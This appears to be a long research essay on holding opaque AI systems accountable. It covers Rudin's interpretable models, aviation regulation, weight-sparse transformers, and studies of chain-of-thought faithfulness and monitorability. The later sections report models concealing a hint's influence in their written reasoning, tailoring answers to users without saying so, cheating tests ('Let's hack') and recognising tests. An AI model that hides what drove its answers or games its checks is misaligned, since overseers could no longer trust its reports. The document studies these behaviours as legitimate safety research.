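In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at the time in about 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% even when counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed something. In the rest, they explained a choice they had not made as specifically and confidently as they explained their real choices.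 One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen wore none.

Hall, Johansson and a colleague found something similar in 2012 with moral opinions, which people may consider more carefully than a choice between faces. They secretly reversed two of each person's answers on a survey, and 69% of the 160 participants missed at least one reversal. Many then argued for the opposite of what they had first marked. None of these experiments tested officials who must give reasons and expect an appeal, and such people might do better.

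In each experiment, researchers changed one thing and compared people's answers. This revealed what had influenced them, or showed that a stated reason was false, without examining a brain. Such tests are much easier with software. A regulator could submit the same loan application 1,000 times with only the postcode changed, whereas nobody can erase a judge's memory and repeat a trial. The results give a forum evidence to compare with a model's stated reasons, even if the forum never learns the mechanism.

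### The argument from a double standard

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) argues that regulators expect explanations from machines that no person could provide. It criticizes, for example, a 2018 report in which a UK House of Lords committee considered it unacceptable to deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could generate a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. A judge can give reasons for a sentence, but no one can trace how the judge's brain weighed them. Appeal courts are also reluctant to overturn a judge's view of whether a witness was credible, even though that view may rest on little more than an impression.

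Zerilli and colleagues still value human reasons, because people can use them to question a decision or plan what to do next. Such reasons belong to what Dennett calls the intentional stance, and Zerilli and colleagues would ask for something similar from machines. For example, an insurer could tell a driver that she would have qualified for its cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night. She could then dispute the figure or drive less at night. A list of the model's weights would not help her do either. Zerilli and colleagues would base the level of scrutiny on the stakes, whether a person or a machine decides. Parole decisions would need regular independent review, while certification might be enough for a system that ranks web pages.

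Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as justification or preventing discrimination, and should consider other ways to achieve them. A causal trace may not be a justification at all. In a passage quoted in Pedeferri's (2021) summary of the paper, Krishnan compares such a trace to the answer of a person who is asked for their reasons and describes their neurons firing.

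A 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues supports Krishnan's point about discrimination. US health systems were using a program to select patients for extra care, and the researchers found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. The program predicted the cost of care, and Black patients had generated lower costs than white patients with the same illnesses. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. To find the disparity and explain it, the researchers needed only good outcome data from health records, which they compared with the scores, and a training explanation of what the program had been built to predict.

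Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply that reasons are of little use when a system malfunctions. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed and killed 189 people. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, and a control system kept pushing it down. An engineer would learn more from the fact that the system relied on a single sensor than from a statement that it "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply. Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that human malfunctions call for similar explanations. When a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily, doctors cite the disorder, not a wish to insult. But engineers can examine and change software far more easily than a brain, and Günther and Kasirzadeh think this control makes people more responsible for what software does.

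This is a good argument for keeping design records, but it does not show that investigators need to trace circuits. They could learn about the single sensor from the aircraft's specifications. A neural network with two sensors that had learned to ignore one would be a harder case, because no specification would mention what it had learned. Even then, engineers who thought to feed the network conflicting readings could discover the fault.

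### Whether a model could be more open than an official

When Zerilli and colleagues wrote, they knew of nobody who had argued that algorithms could be more transparent than people. Caputo (2026) makes that argument about US government agencies in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. The agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI and classed 445 of them as high-impact. Courts cannot examine an official's mind, so the law requires written records and reasons. Caputo thinks this yields accountability for what experts "say they did, not for what they actually did". For example, an examiner who refuses a disability claim may not know the real cause of her decision.

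AI systems are "mechanistically inspectable in ways that human brains are not". In principle, a reviewer could check whether a model had considered an alternative that a member of the public proposed, or whether its official reason was a pretext. Caputo argues that if such checks became reliable, agencies could drop some of the paperwork that now substitutes for them.

Caputo calls this part of the proposal speculative, and in Anthropic's tests so far, most audits missed a motive that the company's researchers had planted, even with its best new tool. The rest of Caputo's plan could start without such tools. Agencies would keep a file on each system's purpose, tests and versions. If changing a model effectively changed the rules, the agency would have to go through a new public procedure. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly.

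Caputo's argument would also limit the double-standard argument. If machines are excused because people are equally opaque, that excuse no longer applies once inspecting machines becomes practical. If an agency could easily check whether its model had relied on an applicant's race but chose not to, it could hardly defend itself by saying that nobody scans its employees' brains.

### Proving that everyone got the same rule

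A rejected applicant may have a simpler worry, which is that the lender applied a different rule to her than to everyone else. In 2017 the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues showed how cryptography could settle this without making the lender disclose its rule. The process has three steps:

1. Before it sees any applications, the lender publishes a commitment, a short string of characters computed from the rule and a secret random number. The string does not reveal the rule, and the lender cannot feasibly find a different rule that would produce the same string.
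2. The lender makes a similar commitment to the data it holds on each applicant.
3. With each decision, the lender supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

If *f* is the rule, *r* the random number and *H* the function that computes the string, the lender publishes *c* = *H*(*f*, *r*). It later proves that it knows an *f* and an *r* that produce *c*, and that *f* applied to this applicant's data *x* gives the decision *y*. If the committed rule is to approve anyone whose income is at least three times the repayments, the lender could not produce a valid proof for refusing someone whose income is three and a half times the repayments.

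A proof that the committed program ran as written does not show that its rule is sensible, or even that the rule does what its authors intended. In 2011 the US government had to cancel the results of its visa lottery because a programming error had drawn 90% of the winners from people who applied in the first two days. Such a proof would not have revealed the error. Kroll and colleagues therefore recommend designing programs so that people can also verify particular properties, such as a fair random draw.

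In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues reported that they could prove, in under 15 minutes, that a language model with 13 billion weights had produced a given output. Such a proof does not explain why the model produced that output, but it could show that the model in use is the one auditors tested. Without that assurance, good test results would be little evidence of how the model in use behaves.

### Copies, punishment and familiar minds

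One person's bad judgment normally affects only that person's cases, whereas every copy of a model makes the same mistake. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each see one patient with a rare disease. If each hospital's doctor independently has a 2% chance of not recognizing it, the doctors will miss about 20 patients and almost certainly fewer than 40. If the hospitals all use one model, and there is a 2% chance that the model can't recognize the disease, the average is still 20, but they will probably miss nobody and might miss all 1,000. A second opinion from another copy would not help, because that copy would also fail to recognize the disease.

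Zerilli and colleagues answer that some people's decisions also reach millions, such as those of a supreme court, and that higher stakes justify more scrutiny for people and machines alike. This concedes much of what the critics want, because a widely used model would then need the scrutiny given to a supreme court rather than a clerk. A stronger reply is that copying also makes errors easier to fix. Once someone finds one, the maker can correct every copy, which is faster than retraining 1,000 doctors. Drugs are a better comparison than officials, because a dangerous side effect can reach everyone who takes a drug. Regulators therefore require trials in stages, collect reports from doctors and order recalls.

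Officials also face punishment, and a model does not. Zerilli and colleagues reply that sanctions exist to counter bad incentives, which machines lack. Experience since 2018 has weakened this reply, because OpenAI's training rewarded a habit that nobody wanted and METR has to screen its test results for agents that cheat. Bryson's argument in *AI & Global Governance* (2018) that penalties should fall on the people behind the system is more convincing. A fine gives the maker a reason to retrain or withdraw a model, even though it cannot deter the model itself.

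Hill's deeper objection, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, is that even if people and machines are equally opaque, human opacity is stable, similar from person to person, and comparatively safe. People discriminate in fairly predictable ways, while an AI system might discriminate in new ways and hide them better. Calling human opacity safe is generous, since human officials have ordered massacres, but human faults are at least familiar, and institutions such as juries and conflict-of-interest rules developed in response to them. Nobody knows how well these safeguards would catch a model's faults. Hill allows that the difference might disappear if an opaque system changed slowly and people had observed it for a long time, which is roughly what London asks for.

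How well the comparisons hold therefore depends on the use:

| Use | Can anyone check the results? | Do tests predict behavior in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading medical scans | Usually, from biopsies or later diagnoses | Fairly well, if the patients and scanners are similar |
| Deciding on loans | Only for loans granted, since nobody learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid | Fairly well, until the economy or the applicants change |
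| Agents with broad access to a company's systems | For some tasks, sometimes only after damage | Less well, because tasks vary and some models recognize tests |
| Choosing wartime targets | Often late or never | Poorly, because conditions change and an enemy adapts |

The case for accountability without seeing the mechanism is strong for medical scans, provided the hospital keeps using the tested version and keeps checking results. It is weaker for loans, though a regulator can still test for discrimination by changing one detail of an application at a time. A broadly capable agent has no short list of approved uses like the one on a drug's label, so a good record on one task may be little evidence of how it will do on the next. For wartime targets, the missing evidence is mostly about outcomes, and people would lack it even if they could read the model.

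### Who answers for an unpredictable system

Each of these replies to the critics assumes that somebody can fairly be held responsible. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that this may be false for machines that learn. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough. Neither the maker nor the operator of a machine that keeps learning in use can fully do so, and the machine itself cannot bear responsibility. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for some harms.

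Seeing the mechanism after an AI system acts would not give anyone control over the action. A perfect trace of why an agent deleted a file, for example, would come too late to prevent the deletion.

The usual answer is that responsibility rests on an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, and could not have predicted which pedestrian it would hit, but is still to blame for choosing to drive. Similarly, a company that releases an agent whose behavior it cannot predict has chosen to take that risk. Bryson would treat AI like any other manufactured product, for which the maker, owner or operator is responsible. Developers would record who changed the code, which data they used and how they tested the system, and would be liable for damage unless they could prove they had taken due care. Bryson opposes making AI systems legal persons because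 people could then use them as shell companies to escape their obligations.

This answer works best when the risk is well understood. Drivers know that drinking causes crashes, but a company may test an agent carefully and still see it fail in a way nobody had reason to expect. The law can make the company pay for the damage anyway, as it often does with owners of dangerous animals. Whether the company also deserves blame is less clear, so part of Matthias's gap may remain even when the victim receives compensation.

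Good records do not ensure that responsibility falls on the right person either. Bryson writes that whenever a driverless car has killed someone, the public has learned within a week what its sensors registered and why it acted as it did, and that the manufacturers have had to answer for it. The first pedestrian death does not fit that description well. An Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in March 2018, and federal investigators published their preliminary findings two months later. The car had detected her about six seconds before the impact and classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking while the computer was driving, to avoid erratic stops, and relied on a safety driver to intervene. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The safety driver, Rafaela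 Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

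## The case for giving control only to systems that can be inspected

Holding a company responsible for a system it could not predict does not undo the harm the system caused. Some critics would therefore act before harm occurs, by giving important decisions only to systems that people can inspect. The best-known argument for this is computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018).

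Rudin objects to the common practice of explaining an opaque model with a second, simpler one. If the simpler model always agreed with the original, nobody would need the original. Wherever the two disagree, the simpler model is wrong about the original. When they agree 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the person who receives an explanation can't tell whether it is one of the wrong ones.

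An explanation can closely match a model's predictions and still be wrong about how the model makes them. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal record alone. Both are correlated with race in the US data Rudin has studied, so an explanation that cites race could match the predictions well even though the model never uses race. Rudin thinks the news organization ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions.

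This argument works best against summaries of a whole model. An explanation of one decision doesn't have to stand in for the model, and a lender can truthfully tell an applicant that she would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. Rudin replies that such statements don't help people combine a score with facts the model lacks. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to allow for that, but many may not know that they need to. If they could read the model, they could see the omission at once.

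### Three rules against COMPAS

Rudin compares COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, with a short list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
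4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, the list and COMPAS have similar rates of correct predictions, false alarms and missed arrests.

CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

(share of people misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of an extra rule. With λ at 0.01, a list of three rules that is wrong about 34% of people scores 0.37, and a list of ten rules that is wrong about 30% scores 0.40, so CORELS would choose the shorter one. The search is hard in the worst case, like the circuit searches that Adolfi and colleagues studied, but on this dataset CORELS found the best possible list in under a minute.

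A short list also reduces the chance of clerical mistakes. If staff have a 1% chance of error on each of 130 items, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). If they enter only age, sex and prior offenses, about 3% will.

A defense lawyer could find grounds to challenge these rules without hiring an expert. The prediction for a 23-year-old with two prior offenses changes from "arrest" to "no arrest" when he turns 24, and a 19-year-old man with no record gets a worse prediction than a woman of the same age. But the list predicts arrests, not crimes, so if the police arrest some groups more readily than others, the rules will reproduce that pattern. Being able to read a model makes such a problem easier to notice but doesn't remove it.

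COMPAS is also an odd example of a black box. Rudin notes that its documentation suggests people could interpret the model if its owner published it. In Burrell's terms, its opacity comes from secrecy, which a court could end by ordering disclosure.

### How often a simple model is good enough

Rudin argues more generally that accurate, readable models probably exist for many problems. Limited data rarely identifies one best model. If a model is right about 70% of 1,000 people, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so another model that scores one point higher may have done so by chance. Many different models can fall within such a margin, and Rudin calls them the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. A larger and more varied set is more likely to include a simple model.

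The same fact troubled researchers who wanted to explain an existing network, because several explanations could fit the network equally well. Someone choosing a new model can take the most readable of the equally accurate candidates. But the people the model judges have more reason to worry, since two equally accurate models may disagree about a particular defendant.

Rudin presents this as a theory that has to be tested on each problem. In her work on predicting electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Being able to read the results helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it revealed faults in the data that her team could then correct. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, interpretable models did as well as opaque ones, although the organizers had asked for a black box with an explanation.

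Later results on tabular data (data that fits in a spreadsheet) are mixed. In 2025 Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven other common methods on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. An additive model gives each factor its own curve and adds up the results, so a reader can see how much age, for instance, contributes to a score. But in the same year Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported that TabPFN, a transformer trained on millions of artificial tables, beat earlier methods by a wide margin on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. So simple models may match the older opaque methods but fall behind the newest ones. A bank or court would need to compare both kinds of model on its own data.

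Inspectable models are harder to build for images, because a rule about single pixels means nothing to a person. Rudin's group built networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. A user can see which parts the network matched, but not why it treats them as similar.

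### Work that no rule list can do

When Rudin wrote, organizations could usually choose between a readable model and an opaque one. Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that this choice has disappeared in many fields because "one cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree". A decision tree can't read a doctor's letter or repair a program.

Leonelli proposes keeping the language model but not letting it make the decision. For a benefits claim, the model would read the documents and propose values for listed items such as income, residency and employment status. A Bayesian network, a diagram of how these items affect one another's probabilities, would check whether the values fit together and calculate how likely the claimant is to qualify. If the values conflicted, the network would have the language model reread the documents. Experts would approve the diagram beforehand,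 and a claimant could challenge a particular step.

The design's weak point is the translation from text to values. If the language model read a monthly income of 1,200 as 12,000, the network would reason correctly from a wrong number, unless it detected a conflict with other evidence. Leonelli calls both this translation and the question of when to stop the repeated checking unsolved. The design is also a proposal, with no test results showing how often it would reach the right decision.

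Companies could restrict agents in a similar way. An agent might propose deleting a file, and a short program that anyone can read would allow the deletion only if a backup exists. This would prevent some of the worst accidents, whatever the agent's reason for acting. It works for actions people can list in advance, but it would help little in judging whether 5,000 lines of code do what the customer wanted.

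### Networks trained to be readable

Another approach is to train language models whose workings are simpler to begin with. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero. A zero weight is a missing connection, so each neuron can receive information from only a few places and send it to only a few. This makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

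The researchers started with an ordinary, or dense, network. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

The models learned from Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 small tasks with two possible answers. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could perform it, fixing every neuron outside the circuit at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit for a task severely damaged performance on that task, which is good evidence that the model relied on that circuit.

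One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the right mark, single or double. The circuit has nine connections and works in two steps:

1. One neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. When the text is about to end, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the other, which tells the model which mark to write.

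Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and compares the average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted from this circuit, before seeing the model fail, that it would make mistakes on long lists. With invented numbers, two opening brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, which is above a threshold of 0.15. Two in 40 tokens give 0.05, so the model would treat a nested list as a flat one. The real model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Critics of interpretability often doubt that such predictions are possible.

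These successes involve very simple behavior. Gao and colleagues chose three tasks for close study because they looked easy, and each took a researcher about a day. Even among these tasks, the bracket circuit was much more entangled with the rest of its network than the one for quotation marks. The researchers also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

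Computation is an even larger obstacle. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. Making sparse models larger improves the balance between ability and readability, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

Researchers hope to use sparse models to study dense ones. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a translator between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other type. A sparse model trained this way on a narrow subject, such as deception, might be affordable.

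Later work examined individual weights. A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something different in another. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, including the OpenAI coding model, can be explained one at a time, and that this is not true of dense models. But if Cammarata is right that the neurons of ordinary networks are already readable, developers may have less reason to pay for sparse ones.

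### How aviation limits machine learning

While such research continues, aviation regulators have had to decide where to allow machine learning. Engineers grade the parts of an aircraft's systems from A, where an error could contribute to a catastrophic accident, to E, where it would not affect safety. In its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wrote that it would initially accept no machine learning in items graded A or B. It would allow systems that learn from unlabeled data only at the low grade D. It explained that applicants do not yet have accepted ways to meet some of the requirements at the highest grades.

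Below those limits, EASA does not require anyone to trace the network's computation. It asks for several other things:

- evidence that the training data are correct and represent the conditions in which the system will operate;
- evidence that the model performs well on new data and in all foreseeable conditions;
- explanations suited to the person who needs them, so that a pilot gets brief, timely information and an accident investigator gets much more detail;
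- recordings that allow monitoring and investigation;
- protection against the remaining risk where nobody can open the "AI black box".

EASA's proposed rules of November 2025 also begin by limiting how critical an AI system may be, and they forbid safety-related systems to keep learning in service, the agency told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter rules and considers black boxes unsuitable for safety systems. By September 2026, EASA had not published its responses to comments on the proposal (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

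One possible way to use a network in more critical equipment is to check every answer it can give. A planned collision-avoidance system relies on a table of the best maneuver for each situation, but the full table is hundreds of gigabytes, and a current flight computer may have 512 megabytes of memory. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, trained small networks to reproduce simplified versions of the table. They then tested the networks on every entry and stored the ones they got wrong in a second, much smaller table, which the system consults first. If a network got 97% of a million entries right, the second table would hold the other 30,000.

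The combined system gives the correct answer for every entry, although nobody has explained how the network works. This is possible only because a complete list of correct answers already exists, and a language model has no such list. The guarantee covers only the listed positions, not every point between them, and the tables for the full system are up to 10,000 times larger.

### The price of refusing

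Rudin's main policy proposal is to forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. This would have little effect on accuracy, and the burden would fall mostly on vendors. *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* (Guillaud, 2026) quotes the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril as saying that nobody will pay for a few conditions that people can apply in their heads. Rudin accepts that a broad mandate could discourage companies from developing useful products. Her milder alternative is to make sellers of opaque models report how accurate interpretable ones are, so that buyers can see what they gain from the opacity.

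Neither proposal would keep a language-model agent out of an important job, because no interpretable model performs equally well. Refusing the agent anyway means giving up whatever good it would do. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, notes that some AI applications allow safety improvements that conventional methods could not achieve. For example, the current collision-avoidance system for aircraft often gives false alarms, and its replacement won't fit on existing hardware without some form of compression.

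Whether to reject an opaque system depends on a risk that is hard to estimate. Suppose the system would prevent ten deaths a year but might have a hidden flaw that would cause 100. Using it saves lives on average only if the chance of the flaw causing those deaths in a given year is below 10%. Where testing can't establish whether the risk is that low, being able to inspect the system could justify giving up a good deal of performance.

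Competition makes it harder for a company to keep refusing opaque systems. EASA's limits bind every manufacturer that wants its approval, so a cautious company doesn't lose European orders to a less cautious one. A software company that gave up opaque agents on its own would have no such protection. Its rivals would keep the speed and lower costs, and its former customers might end up relying on opaque systems anyway. The rule is therefore easier to apply where an authority already controls entry, as with aircraft or bail decisions, than in ordinary software. Even in aviation the limits may change, since EASA extended its draft guidance in June 2026 to advanced automation, including operations with no human user present (EASA, 2026).

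## Whether a model's own account of its reasons can be trusted

A company that relies on opaque agents can look for the reasons behind their actions by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out, if it has access to it. If that text is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the behavior, the company can learn why an agent acted without tracing any circuits. If it isn't, a stated reason may be as unreliable as Claude's claim that it carried the one when adding 36 and 59.

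A model's false account of its reasons can be as fluent as a true one, so reading it more carefully won't show whether it is true. Researchers therefore create cases in which they already know what influenced the model's answer.

### Planting a hint

The standard test works like this:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
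3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the written reasoning in those cases admits that the hint played a part.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and switches to the hinted answer on 200 of them, and its reasoning mentions the hint's influence in 50 of those 200 cases. Its faithfulness rate is 50 ÷ 200, or 25%. In the other 150 cases, the reasoning would give a reader the wrong explanation. The rate excludes the 800 questions where the model didn't switch, because nothing shows that the hint affected those answers.

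The hint may not have caused a few of the switches. If an irrelevant sentence in its place would have produced 20 of the same switches, the hint caused only 180, and the rate would be closer to 28%.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues ran this test on two early reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful reasoning was longer than the faithful reasoning, so brevity alone does not explain why the models left out the hint.

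In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of them, or 69.7%. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the variation.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% this time, nearly twice its earlier result. Young suggests that blunter hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment account for the difference. The definition does affect the scores. The 69.7% comes from an AI judge that decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint, while a second method, which searched for keywords and sent only unclear cases to a panel of AI judges, gave 82.6%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models for faithfulness by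 the second method, at 98.9%, but seventh by the first, at 68.3%.

The two methods differed most when the hint was a professor's opinion. The keyword method counted 97.3% of those cases as faithful and the judge only 53.9%, probably because a model can mention the professor's opinion without admitting that it relied on it. Young did not have people label a sample of cases, which might have shown whether the keyword method or the judge was more accurate. A percentage from a hint test therefore means little without knowing what counted as an admission.

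Young also searched for the keywords separately in the reasoning and the final answers, and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning and 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this as suppression, but a final answer is usually much shorter than the reasoning and may leave out the hint for that reason. Either way, a user who sees only the answer learns much less than one who can also read the reasoning.

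### Hints that arrive through tools

An agent is more likely to pick up a hint from an email or a browser history than from a remark about a professor. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models on such hints in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...*. In one scenario, a county board was to vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model had information about the user's political views. This information appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output, and it was either a plain summary of the views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them.

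They then checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user. This is a stricter test than looking for a mention of the user's politics, because a model can mention them and then argue for that side without recording a decision to do so. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the information came from a tool, and also when they had to infer the preference.

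A low rate of admission doesn't always mean a lot of hidden influence. If *F* is the share of answers that follow the preference and *V* is the share of those in which the reasoning says so, then

hidden share = *F* × (1 − *V*)

Suppose one model follows the preference in 500 of 1,000 cases and discloses this in 60% of them, which leaves 200 cases undisclosed. A second model follows the preference in only 100 of the 1,000 cases and discloses this in 20% of them, which leaves 80. The second model has a lower disclosure rate but would mislead its readers less often.

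In the actual tests, the hidden share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool outputs than for user messages on every model. These shares include some answers that would have matched the preference anyway, since each preference was for one of only two sides. Gema and colleagues limited this problem by using only scenarios on which the model took no firm position without the information. Telling models to name the source of everything they relied on narrowed the gap on seven models and widened it on four. On some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because hidden influence from user messages rose.

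The researchers also had a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the transcripts and score how far each answer had been tailored. Given one tailored and one untailored answer, it would score the tailored one higher 71–73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For this kind of influence, a monitor gained very little from reading the reasoning as well as the answer. Access to the reasoning added one or two percentage points when the preference was in the user's message and made no detectable difference when it came from a tool.

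### Whether leaving something out makes an account false

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that hint tests confuse an incomplete account with an unfaithful one. Any short description of a computation spread across a whole network must leave out most of the computation. In some of the models they studied, more than half of the reasoning that failed a hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. When they allowed more computation for answering, models mentioned hints much more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

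Researchers can also cut the written reasoning short or insert a mistake, then check whether the answer changes. If it stays the same, the model probably didn't need that part of the text. *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, a 2026 paper, cites evidence that models sometimes keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer, so the later steps can look important without affecting the answer.

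Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint the text didn't mention could still affect the answer through the written reasoning. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to write down only the arguments for C, and those arguments might then lead it to answer C. The reasoning would have produced the answer, but a reader wouldn't learn about the professor's opinion, which might be the most important part of the explanation. The finding shows that the text can matter even when a model fails a hint test, but it gives less support to the idea that people can rely on the text to learn why a system acted.

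In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that a model's written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They would still use it for communication and monitoring, but they want anyone who presents it as an explanation to test its faithfulness and report the result.

Nguyen and colleagues would let a forum judge a model's rationale even if the model wrote it after acting, but such a rationale could easily mislead the forum. The models they trained on unfair behavior justified concealing information with phrases like "setting boundaries", which also appear in good advice.

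### Why hard tasks need written reasoning

The best argument for trusting a model's written reasoning applies to tasks that the model can't do without writing it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations, made this argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025).

A transformer passes each word through a fixed stack of layers, and information travels only upward through the stack. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes it down. The written words then go in at the bottom as new input, so the text serves as working memory.

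Suppose a model has 100 layers, and each can carry out one step that depends on the step before. A calculation with 1,000 such steps needs at least ten passes through the layers, so the model has to write down intermediate results at least nine times. Real layers don't correspond to steps this neatly, but for any long enough chain of dependent steps, the model has to write intermediate results in its text.

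Korbak and colleagues expect people to be able to read a model's written reasoning by default, because models learn from human writing and tend to use words as people do. Models that cheat on a task have often written about it in their reasoning, with phrases such as "Let's hack". The researchers say a model might write out its reasoning because the task is too hard otherwise, or merely because it tends to. A tendency is less dependable, since it could disappear in a later model without making that model less capable.

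Even on a hard task, a model's written reasoning only has to include what the model needs to finish. A model comparing bids for a contract might need to write out pages of arithmetic, but it wouldn't need to write that it favored one supplier because of something in an email. Some harmful acts, such as deleting the wrong database with a single command, are so easy that a model may need no written reasoning to carry them out.

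Training can also make written reasoning less informative, but *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes a way to train models so that their reasoning is easier to monitor.

### How researchers measure monitorability

Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually another AI model, can tell from the available evidence what a model is doing. It does not require full faithfulness, because a model's reasoning can omit a great deal and still reveal an attempt to cheat.

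Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, have an AI model rate the text of a chain of thought for legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text contains everything a person would need to reach the same output). Several leading models scored high on both in October 2025. But a complete, readable argument for answer C would also score high if the model had chosen C because of a hint.

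OpenAI's method tests whether a monitor gets the right answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model's release in September, describes three kinds of test:

- The researchers change something, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to say whether the change influenced the model's answer.
- The model solves a problem that has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps it took.
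- The model produces something with a property that researchers can check, such as code that cheats its tests, and the monitor has to predict whether the property is present.

The monitor may see only the reasoning, only the actions and answers, or everything. Its score is the share of real cases it detects multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. If it detects 80% and clears 90%, it scores 0.72. A monitor that always gives the same verdict scores zero, because it either detects nothing or clears nothing. A monitor that tosses a coin scores 0.25.

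### The decline in 2026

By this measure, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths. This is mainly because Astra writes less, and sometimes writes nothing. When OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, much of the difference disappeared.

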